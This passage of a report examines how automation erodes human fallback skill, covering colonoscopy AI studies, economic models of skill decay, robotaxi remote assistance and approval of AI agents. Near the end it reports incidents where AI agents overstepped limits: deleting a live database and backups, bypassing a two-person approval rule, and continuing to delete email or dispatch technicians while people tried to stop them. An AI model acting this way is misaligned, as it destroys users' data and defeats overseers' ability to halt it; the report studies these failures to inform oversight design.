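Even if the AI did cause the fall, skill decay is a doubtful explanation, because three months is a short time for experts to forget how to spot an adenoma, and they were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time. They make this argument to rule out other trends over time, but it applies just as well to decay.

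One proposed explanation is that people who rely on a decision aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. That change in effort and habit is closer to complacency than to forgetting. In an eye-tracking experiment, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. In another experiment, people reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer support. Doctors who have stopped searching thoroughly could presumably start again the same day, but only if they still remember what to look for.

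Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose "skill reallocation" instead. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and move their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing hidden folds of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is absent or wrong, but a fallback operator's whole job is to use those abilities.

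Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed trials to test whether the effect was real. The paper also has a correction. Bauer (2026) mentions the correction and the dispute over cause in *The Institutional Window*, an economic model of how firms could signal their experts' fallback skill, and treats the result as one data point among several. Papers published in September and October 2026 still cite the original detection rates. One of them, the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians and found only this study.

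### What happened after the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 examinations between late 2021 and mid-2025. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, which can be determined without a laboratory result.

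| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but almost none of that gain remained after they lost it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more and two stayed about the same.

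The trial can't rule out a modest loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of up to about 5 percentage points, so a decline half the size of the Polish one could have gone undetected. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones had about two years to improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden some decay. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, but improvement over time could have hidden some decay there too.

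The Polish and Norwegian findings could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days of the same week, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. A recovery without retraining would suggest that the doctors' habits had changed, not that their skills had decayed. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing from the AI while they used it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

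The Polish situation is more relevant to a fallback operator. When a system fails, the person who takes over was relying on it earlier that day and has had no time to get used to working without it.

### Learning a skill with AI help

The doctors in the Polish study and the pilots in the 747 simulator had learned their work before automation took over part of it. People who start with the automation may never learn to work without it. In a 2026 experiment that Gan and Gan cite, Shen and Tamkin studied programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. On average, those with AI help understood the library less well than those without it, but some ways of using the help preserved learning.

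These programmers did not already know the library, so the experiment was about learning a new skill. Someone who lets an AI write the code can finish the task without learning enough to find a fault in that code later. The experiment does not show what happens to an expert who stops programming, or how fast an existing skill fades.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment, had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The harm appeared to come from help that replaced their own reasoning. But because people chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the others in ways the first solo round did not capture.

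*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to the teams in two major international contests, those whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The same pattern did not appear among users linked to those teams. The paper favours the explanation that contests without AI select for people who practise alongside AI rather than letting it do the work for them.

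AI may even help some beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is still unknown whether AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show only what they produce with it, so an employer can learn little from them about what those people could do alone.

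Casner and colleagues' finding about hand skills is the most reassuring result from aviation, but they warn that it assumes pilots mastered those skills at the start and may not hold if airlines emphasize basic flying less in training. Bainbridge had raised the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

### From a weaker test score to a worse emergency

In the simulator and the clinics, people who routinely work with automation performed poorly, or worse than before, without it. That automation caused this is an inference, because neither study had a comparison group. A group of Polish clinics that had no AI that winter would have shown whether detection was falling anyway, and a group of pilots who still navigated by beacon would have shown whether pilots did poorly in the simulator regardless of automation. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in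 which each doctor would spend periods with and without AI in random order. Gan and Gan, who also conclude that no existing evidence isolates the cause, propose linking records of what people practise at work to repeated tests of what they can do unaided. Researchers who model skill loss mathematically assume that automation causes it and work out the consequences.

The tests don't directly show whether this loss of skill makes real emergencies worse. The false-airspeed test came closest to a real emergency, and most of the pilots eventually diagnosed the fault. A real co-pilot could have helped them, but the colleague beside them had been told not to offer advice. On the other hand, the pilots expected to be tested, and nobody's life depended on the result.

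In the Polish clinics, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before the AI was introduced to 0.063 afterwards. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to show that patients were not harmed, and lower detection rates generally go with more cancers later. But they don't suggest that the doctors were missing the most dangerous growths.

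Accident reports usually can't show whether a crew's skills faded. Investigators can establish that a crew lacked a skill, as the BEA did for Air France 447, but they rarely have a record of how well the same pilots flew before automation did most of the flying.

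## Why more reliable automation can leave a weaker fallback

If people lose skill because automation does their work, a more reliable system could make the loss worse, because fallback operators practise on failures and a reliable system produces few of them. In 2026 several researchers, mostly in economics and management, modelled this idea mathematically. They assume that automation causes the loss, which the pilot and colonoscopy studies could not prove. Their papers are preprints that have not been peer reviewed, and their numbers are illustrative, not measured. The models can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not how large the effect is in a real cockpit or clinic.

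### How much engagement keeps skill steady

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI system does a task better than the worker who backs it up. If the system fails, which happens with probability π, the worker does the task alone. The firm chooses the worker's engagement, h, from 0 (the task is left to the system) to 1 (the worker is fully involved). Engagement includes close checking as well as hands-on work.

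Skill grows at a rate φ when an engaged worker meets a failure, and erodes at a rate γ when the worker is disengaged. The gain in each period is therefore proportional to φπh and the loss to γ(1 − h). Skill holds steady when the two are equal:

φπh = γ(1 − h)

Solving for h gives the engagement needed to keep skill where it is:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same rate (φ = γ), this simplifies to 1/(1 + π). A system that fails 10 per cent of the time then requires 91 per cent engagement, and one that fails 1 per cent of the time requires 99 per cent. In this case, the share of work that the firm can leave to the machine roughly equals the machine's failure rate. Less engagement is needed if people learn more from each failure. If φ is ten times γ, a 1 per cent failure rate requires 91 per cent engagement instead of 99.

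Singh and colleagues published the formula in June 2026 and presented it as a formal version of Bainbridge's argument. An August version of Bauer's paper listed the result as new, but a later version credits it to Singh and colleagues.

Bauer applied the formula to several occupations. For radiology, with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the required engagement is 92 per cent, which would mean radiologists reading more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the AI. For software development, with a failure rate of 30 per cent, it is 75 per cent. Bauer chose learning and erosion rates of plausible size instead of estimating them from data. The software failure rate comes largely from 2022 and 2023 studies of security flaws in AI-written code, so it may be too high for current tools. A failure rate of 3 per cent would raise the required engagement to 97 per cent.

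The formula gives no time scale, so a worker with too little engagement may lose very little skill over a whole career if erosion is slow enough. The underlying model also assumes that learning and erosion are both proportional to the skill gap between the worker and the AI. Under that assumption, a worker who is nearly as good as the AI forgets almost nothing, and one who is better forgets nothing. The gap cancels out of the formula, but the assumption makes the model a poor guide to how highly skilled people lose skill.

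### Do people learn only from failures?

The 99 per cent figure depends on the assumption that an engaged worker learns nothing from the cases the system handles correctly. Bauer also gives a version without it. Suppose that a normal case teaches a fraction κ as much as a failure does. The required engagement is then

h = γ/(φ[π + κ(1 − π)] + γ)

The table shows the results when φ = γ.

| What a normal case teaches, compared with a failure | 10% failure rate | 1% failure rate | 0.1% failure rate |
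|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| A fifth as much | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Half as much | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| Just as much | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a worker learns a fifth as much from a normal case as from a failure, they need 83 per cent engagement at a 1 per cent failure rate, so the firm can leave 17 per cent of the work to the machine instead of only 1 per cent. Making the system more reliable still raises the required engagement, though only slightly, unless workers learn as much from normal cases as from failures.

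Nobody has measured κ. Bauer thinks it is close to zero and cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of breast X-rays rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. That experiment shows how easily a wrong suggestion can mislead people, not how much they learn from checking correct ones. The studies of airline pilots suggest that κ is higher, at least for manual control. They linked better hand flying to recent practice, and pilots presumably get most of that practice on flights where nothing goes wrong.

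The value of κ probably depends on the kind of engagement and on the skill. A pilot who flies a normal approach by hand practises nearly everything another approach requires, whereas someone who approves a correct answer at a glance practises very little. Even hands-on work may teach little about diagnosing faults if none occur. A single value of κ could therefore be too low for control skills and too high for diagnosis.

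### Why a firm may let the skill fade

Engagement lowers the firm's output today because the worker is worse at the task than the AI. If workers cannot leave for another employer, the firm's only benefit is having a more capable worker when the AI fails later. Singh and colleagues show that as future failures become rarer, this benefit shrinks and the firm withdraws engagement. Meanwhile, the worker needs more engagement to keep the skill.

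This can happen abruptly, as their illustration shows. The AI's performance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fails 45 per cent of the time now and 35 per cent in the next period. Their equations give the firm a target for worker skill of about 0.25 in the next period, which is low partly because more skilled workers earn higher wages. The firm fully engages workers whose skill is below 0.22, partly engages those between 0.22 and 0.29, and does not engage anyone above 0.29.

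If the future failure rate is 30 per cent instead of 35, the same equations give a skill target of about 0.08. The firm then engages none of the workers the model covers, because their skill would exceed the target even after a period of disuse. But holding skill steady at the future failure rate would require 67 per cent engagement, up from 63.

These failure rates are far higher than those of an autopilot or a plant controller. In the model, the firm also loses only the revenue from work that the person could not complete when the AI failed. An airline or a chemical company could lose far more from one badly handled emergency, which would justify preserving skill even if failures were very rare. The result applies best to ordinary work in which failures are frequent and cost little.

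The result also changes when workers can move between firms. Singh and colleagues assume that employers pay similar wages for similar skill, so firms compete for workers partly by offering jobs that build skill. A firm may then engage its more skilled workers to attract and keep them, even if it rarely needs them as a fallback. In this case, greater reliability can raise or lower engagement.

Skill can fade even when the person who decides how much to automate foresees the loss. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who decides how much a worker should use AI. The AI never fails, but output still depends partly on the worker's skill, which grows with practice and fades with AI use. In the model, a worker who uses AI half the time has, in the long run, half of their potential skill.

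If a moderately useful AI tool helps beginners and experts equally, the manager's best choice is to use it for an eighth of the work, given the learning and discount rates in one of Caosun and Aral's examples. The worker's output rises by 11 per cent at first, drops below its original level after about seven periods, and eventually settles 1.6 per cent below that level. The manager still adopts the tool because the early gains are worth more to them than the later losses.

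A worker could reasonably make this choice for themselves. But when a manager makes it, and either cares less about the future than the worker does or ignores the skill's value outside the firm, the worker ends up worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

The model assumes a strong link between AI use and skill. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed no significant loss of skill, although AI that marks polyps on a screen replaces much less of the work than full AI use does in the model. The long-run loss in the example is also small. It could matter more in an emergency, but the model can't be used to test that because it assumes the AI never fails.

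### A better checker and worse checking without it

Gan and Gan study an organisation that looks for a particular kind of error, such as a fault in a software update. Staff and an automated checker both contribute evidence, but the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time in the long run, however accurate it is. A "better" checker is one that is more accurate while it is working.

The model uses d′, the measure of sensitivity from the inspector example. When sources of evidence are independent, their values of d′² add. Someone without specialist training contributes 0.25, staff expertise adds K, and the three checkers in the illustration add 2.25, 6.25 or 16. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound cases, it detects a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors.

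Suppose expertise, K, rises from 2 to 3. When the least accurate checker is working, detection rises from 68 to 76 per cent. When the most accurate one is working, detection rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, because the organisation already catches more than 99 per cent of errors. When no checker is working, detection rises from 44 to 56 per cent. Averaged over the time the checker is and isn't working, the extra expertise adds about 8.4 percentage points with the least accurate checker and 2.5 with the most accurate. An organisation with the most accurate checker therefore has less reason to pay for the expertise, even though it is just as useful during an interruption.

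The full model repeats this decision over many periods. Staff lose 15 per cent of their expertise each period and replace it through routine practice or separate training, both of which cost money. The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and anticipates the loss of skill, so the result does not depend on complacency. The table shows what happens when a checker fails after working for a long time.

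| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most accurate | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the most accurate checker keeps a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, its staff detect 21.5 per cent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 per cent expected of people without specialist training. Most of the gap between the organisations closes within ten periods, because rebuilding starts immediately and takes effect in the next period. A period could be a week or a year, so this recovery could be very slow.

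The result depends on a better checker making additional expertise less useful. Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable. This can happen in their own model when the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms.

The model also covers only interruptions that staff know about. If the checker failed silently, staff would keep relying on it while it missed errors, and nobody would start rebuilding expertise. The 21.5 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to how people would perform before they noticed the problem. The model leaves out automation complacency and loss of situation awareness, either of which could make a sudden switch to unaided work harder.

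### Retraining after the checker has failed

If an organisation lets expertise run down and plans to retrain its staff when it needs them, expertise can fall too low before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan show this with a short calculation. In their example, detecting enough errors requires expertise of 1.0, staff lose 10 per cent of their expertise per period, and new training first helps four periods after an interruption begins. An organisation that starts with exactly 1.0 has 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 in the next three periods, so it falls short in all three before the new training helps.

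To stay at 1.0 or above until then, it must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372. Its stock then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.000. In general, if a share q of the expertise survives each period and new training takes L periods to help, the starting stock must be the required level divided by q^(L − 1). With the same 10 per cent loss and a delay of 12 periods, the organisation would need to start with about 3.2 times the required level.

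Less of this reserve is needed if training is already under way. If trainees were due to add 0.1 in each period, they would exactly replace the loss, and a starting stock of 1.0 would be enough. The calculation leaves out any skill that staff may regain by working without the checker.

The extra reserve of skill matters for long interruptions, such as losing an outside service for several months. Drivers and pilots neither lose skill nor have time to retrain during a takeover that lasts seconds or minutes, so they need enough skill at the start but no extra to cover decay.

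### Lowest average loss or a guaranteed minimum

Over the long run, counting both normal operation and interruptions, the organisation with the most accurate checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the least accurate checker. During interruptions alone, the organisation with the most accurate checker does worse, missing 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. This is not a mistake by its own standard, because a policy that minimises the average cost of errors and upkeep accepts poor performance during interruptions in exchange for lower costs overall.

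That may be sensible if each missed error does modest harm and the total is what matters, but much less so if one missed error could destroy a plant. Gan and Gan contrast this approach with a guaranteed minimum, such as being able to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. An organisation can meet its target for average losses and still fall far short of this minimum.

In their illustration, the guarantee adds little to the cost of using the most accurate checker. When all the organisations start with the same expertise, the one with the least accurate checker already meets the 50 per cent minimum, at a cost of 1.835 per period in the model's units. The one with the most accurate checker has a cost of 0.701, and meeting the minimum adds 0.106, or about 15 per cent. This organisation could therefore keep its checker and strengthen its fallback for a total of 0.807, less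 than half the cost of using the least accurate checker.

An organisation has less reason to keep expertise if it doesn't bear the full cost of its mistakes. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm keeps so little expertise that it detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it. Greater liability would give it a reason to keep more, but even an organisation that pays for all the harm has no reason to meet a minimum level of expertise that costs more than it saves.

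Minimising average loss also requires a good estimate of how often interruptions happen and how long they last. An organisation may have seen too few interruptions to make that estimate, which a guaranteed minimum does not need. The averages above assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. But one faulty system change might both disable the checker and introduce errors, and a policy that didn't account for this would keep too little expertise.

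Staff can also detect more errors during an interruption by accepting more false alarms. If the organisation with the most accurate checker raises its false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent, detection at the start of an interruption rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without extra training. Staff would have to hold back or re-examine one sound case in five, which might be tolerable for software updates but not for a control room that must act on every alarm.

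### Measurements that would test the models

To use the engagement formula, an employer would need to know how fast unaided skill fades and how much people learn from each failure and each normal case. A direct test would be to randomly assign equally skilled people to systems that fail at different rates, keep their engagement the same, and later test them without the system. If the people with the more reliable system did as well as the others, failures would not be the main source of learning. Comparing people who work through normal cases themselves with people who only approve them would help measure κ for each kind of engagement.

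To test their model, Gan and Gan propose introducing an automated checker to different teams in random order. Researchers would test how each team performed without the checker, both before and after it was introduced. At any date, some teams would have had the checker longer than others, so the researchers could separate its effect from changes that affected everyone, such as the heavier workload at the Polish clinics. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training to show whether it prevented a decline.

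These tests would need many cases. In the illustration, the organisation with the intermediate checker would lose 0.37 units of d′² in one period without practice or training. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure its staff's d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice that loss. Researchers would have to use more cases, combine results from many people or wait several periods between tests.

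If teams practised less but still detected errors just as well without the checker, that would count against the model, because skill would be fading more slowly than the model assumes, or not at all. Researchers would also need to check whether staff and the checker tend to miss the same errors. If they do, their evidence is not independent, and adding their separate values of d′² would overstate how well they detect errors together.

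## One person covering many vehicles or AI agents

A company saves little labour if every automated system needs its own fallback operator. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) note in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that one remote operator per driverless vehicle would be uneconomical. One person therefore usually covers a group of vehicles, or several programs running at once, and can't follow any of them closely. A driver who looks up from a phone has been sitting in the same traffic, but a remote operator may have seen nothing of the street before the call arrives, and has to work out from camera images where the vehicle is, what is around it and why it stopped. The operator may then have to do the same for a vehicle in another city.

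Sharing an operator also depends on the systems needing help at different times, and a little arithmetic shows how much.

### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help every ten hours. That makes 1,000 minutes of work every 600 minutes, so fewer than two people are busy on average. If the calls come at random and vary in length but average one minute, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait on an ordinary day. The last column of the table shows what happens if every vehicle calls once within the same ten minutes.

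| People on duty | Average wait on an ordinary day | Time to answer everyone in a surge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 5 | half a second | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 20 | almost none | 50 minutes |
| 100 | almost none | 10 minutes |

A team of five looks too large on an ordinary day, when each person is busy only a third of the time, but in the surge the average caller waits about an hour and a half. A team of a hundred could keep up, but each person would have nothing to do for 98 per cent of an ordinary day.

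The ordinary-day figures assume that vehicles need help independently of one another. A power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update can leave many needing help at once, especially if they all run the same software and are therefore likely to need help in the same situations. A manager who sets staffing from months of normal records will see no sign of this problem until the first surge in requests.

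### Advising a car and driving it

Remote staff can work as drivers, who steer and brake a driverless car over a data link, or as advisers, who answer a question or suggest a path while the car's software does the driving. Delay on the link matters much more for remote drivers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven US companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An adviser helping a stopped car can tolerate that delay, and the wait for someone to become free matters more.

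Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has about 70 advisers on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They respond to requests from a car's software rather than watching the cars, and the software can reject their suggestions. In a letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that most requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

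All seven companies refused to tell the Senator's office how often their staff step in, but Waymo's figures put an upper limit on the average staff time per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provide about 400,000 rides, so staff spend at most about 1 minute 45 seconds per ride, including idle time. That average doesn't show how many cars might need help at once.

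Advising is easier than the takeovers in the driving experiments because the adviser doesn't have to take control of a moving car within seconds. But the adviser still has to understand the scene. In a case the NTSB investigated, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote adviser the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The adviser answered incorrectly, and the car illegally passed the bus while its stop sign was out.

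Every company had assured the Senator's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it detects, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But when a car sends a question because its software couldn't resolve it, the car has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an adviser for confirmation and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed replies added to congestion.

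Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. If they made all 7,000 crossings, each car met more than eight dark signals on average, so a car could have joined the queue several times.

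The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in that area. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it was probably counting stops, since only 829 cars were there. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

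Even so, the stopped Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, the authority reports. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes to report a blocked road, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Advisers who answer calls in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move until somebody helps the one in front of it.

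Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of calls. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a company manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should work for the next power cut, but it may do little for an earthquake or a flood, which could raise many different questions at once and also damage the phone network.

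### When a person is too busy to be asked

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. Dropping them shortens the queue but removes a human check. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model this trade-off mathematically. In their model, tasks arrive at random and an AI system gives each one a risk score. Tasks that score above a threshold join a queue for a fixed team of experts, and the AI handles the rest. Sometimes the AI becomes less reliable, and a task with a given score is then more likely to go wrong than before.

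Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold rises as the queue grows, which reserves the experts for the riskiest tasks. The threshold falls when the AI becomes less reliable, which sends the experts more work. The queue may grow at the same time as the AI becomes less reliable, and the manager then has to balance the two effects.

When more tasks need human review than the experts can handle, no threshold for requesting review is good enough. Suppose 1,000 tasks arrive every hour and ten experts can each review 12 an hour. If 8 per cent of tasks normally need review for safety, the experts have 80 to do each hour and room for 120. If the AI deteriorates and 20 per cent need review, 200 arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 80 an hour. After three hours, 240 tasks are waiting. Even if the AI then returns to normal, the team can clear only 40 of them an hour and needs another six hours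 to catch up. The manager can accept the delay or let risky tasks through without review, but can't avoid both without more experts or a better AI.

Waymo says its cars could already handle most dark traffic signals. If so, many of the requests added little safety, and under the model they should be dropped in a surge. A surge is harder to manage when it is caused by something the cars handle badly.

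The model is probably too optimistic about people. It assumes that the manager knows at once when the AI has become unreliable, and it includes no penalty for experts' mistakes. As the school bus case shows, an adviser who answers hurriedly and without context can make a serious mistake.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps on a user's behalf, such as repairing software or clearing an inbox. Many agents pause for the user's approval before certain actions. Waymo's cars request remote assistance when a situation is ambiguous, but an agent may request approval for every action of a given type, and nearly all of those actions are harmless. The approver is then doing the same job as the radar operators, with the same tendency towards complacency.

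Suppose an agent sends its user 200 requests a day and 1 in 2,000 would do harm. The user will see a harmful request about every ten working days. A user who approves everything unread will make the right decision 99.95 per cent of the time. Reading each request properly for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes a day for one agent and more than eight hours for five.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that the user has too many roles, because the person trying to get a task done must also judge each step and foresee its consequences. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them. In one study they cite, experienced developers coped by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and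 assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Their larger claim is that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, because long use weakens the critical thinking and knowledge that checking it requires. They add that developers often train AI models on human feedback, so careless approval could also make later models worse. This is a position paper, and its support is uneven. The accounts of tedium with coding agents are mostly self-reports, and some of the evidence of mental decline comes from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The claim about attention has much stronger evidence behind it, from decades of vigilance research.

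Usage records can show how often people approve or interrupt an agent, but these rates are hard to interpret. In the example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95 per cent of requests, and a user who read nothing would approve 100 per cent. Interruptions may become rarer because the agent has improved or because the user has stopped watching. They may become more common when an experienced user stops approving each step and instead watches the work, interrupting when it goes wrong. To judge whether oversight is working, a researcher needs to know how many actions people should have stopped and how many of those they did stop.

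### Work that can wait and work that is over in seconds

Supervising an AI agent often involves less time pressure than flying an aircraft. A pilot can't pause an aircraft to think, but an agent that needs approval can often wait overnight without harm. Meanwhile, the user can read the record of what it has done, ask a colleague, and rebuild the situation awareness that a driver has only seconds to recover. Users can also undo many actions, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a file. Because this kind of work involves no hurried takeover, the research on takeover times has little bearing on it.

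Other actions leave almost no time to intervene. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 reported incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 overlapping types of failure. In one incident, a coding agent working on a routine task deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. That would be plenty of time for a driver who was watching the road and saw a lorry stop, but the agent's user would have had to be reading its output at that moment, recognise what the command would do and find a way to stop it.

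An agent can be hard to stop even when someone is watching it. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and shut down the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Undoing an action also depends on what is left afterward. The deleted database had backups, but the agent had access to those too.

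An approval step doesn't reliably prevent such losses. An agent at Amazon, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent then took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues found other cases in which no approval step covered the critical operation.

Wang and colleagues classed 453 of the 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the system took the lead. In 60 incidents people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those were high-autonomy cases. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from these counts, such as that autonomy causes late discovery, because the counts describe what the press and the databases recorded, not how often agents fail.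 Cases where a user refuses a harmful request in time don't make the news, just as flights saved by their crews rarely appear in accident files.

The collection is also incomplete and very broad. When the researchers checked 280 database records that their search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that they missed roughly 230 in all. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots, smart speakers and a Tesla on Autopilot, so many of the 695 incidents have little to do with a person supervising a program that acts independently. The individual cases are more useful here than the totals, since a single nine-second deletion shows that some actions finish before anyone could read what is happening.

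### When AI repairs the routine faults

Software companies keep engineers on call to repair services that fail, and AI tools now do part of this work. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, describes tools that inspect alerts, form hypotheses, search the system's records, check recent changes and apply a fix. Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, is glad that nobody has to wake up for a simple capacity problem. But he worries that engineers will lose touch with their systems, because handling routine incidents was also a safe way to learn how those systems behave and fail.

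An engineer who deals with a full disk or a slow database every week learns which services depend on each other and what normal readings look like. Once a tool handles those faults, the engineer gets a call only when the tool fails. By then the tool may have restarted servers or reversed a recent update, so the engineer, like Bainbridge's plant operators, has to separate the original fault from the effects of the attempted repairs. If several services share the faulty part, the engineer will also get several calls at once.

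Sometimes people have to stop the tool itself. In one case in Wang and colleagues' collection, an Australian telecoms company's incident-management bot repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake, and kept doing so while staff tried to stop it.

Kalache predicts that the average repair time will fall while complex incidents take longer. A manager who looks only at the average will miss the second change. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a month that take 30 minutes each and 5 hard ones that take four hours each. The average is 40.5 minutes. If a tool cuts the routine repairs to 5 minutes, but the engineers, now out of practice, take twice as long on each hard one, the average still falls by 29 per cent, to 28.75 minutes.

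Kalache gives no data for this prediction, and he works for Rootly, a company that makes incident-response tools and has helped develop the kind of simulated incidents he recommends as a remedy. A rise in average repair time wouldn't confirm it, because once a tool handles the easy faults, the ones left for engineers will take longer on average even if the engineers are as good as ever. To test the prediction, a company would have to grade each incident's difficulty separately from whether the tool solved it, then compare repair times for equally hard incidents before and after the tool arrived.

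## Keeping the person at work during normal operation

Engineers become less familiar with their services when a tool clears the everyday faults for them. A designer can prevent this by leaving people some of the everyday work, even if the machine could do all of it. The person and the machine can take turns, or both can act on the same control. The person can do the work while the machine checks for mistakes, or can reach a decision before seeing the machine's answer. On ordinary days, each of these arrangements might perform worse than the machine would alone.

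### Taking turns

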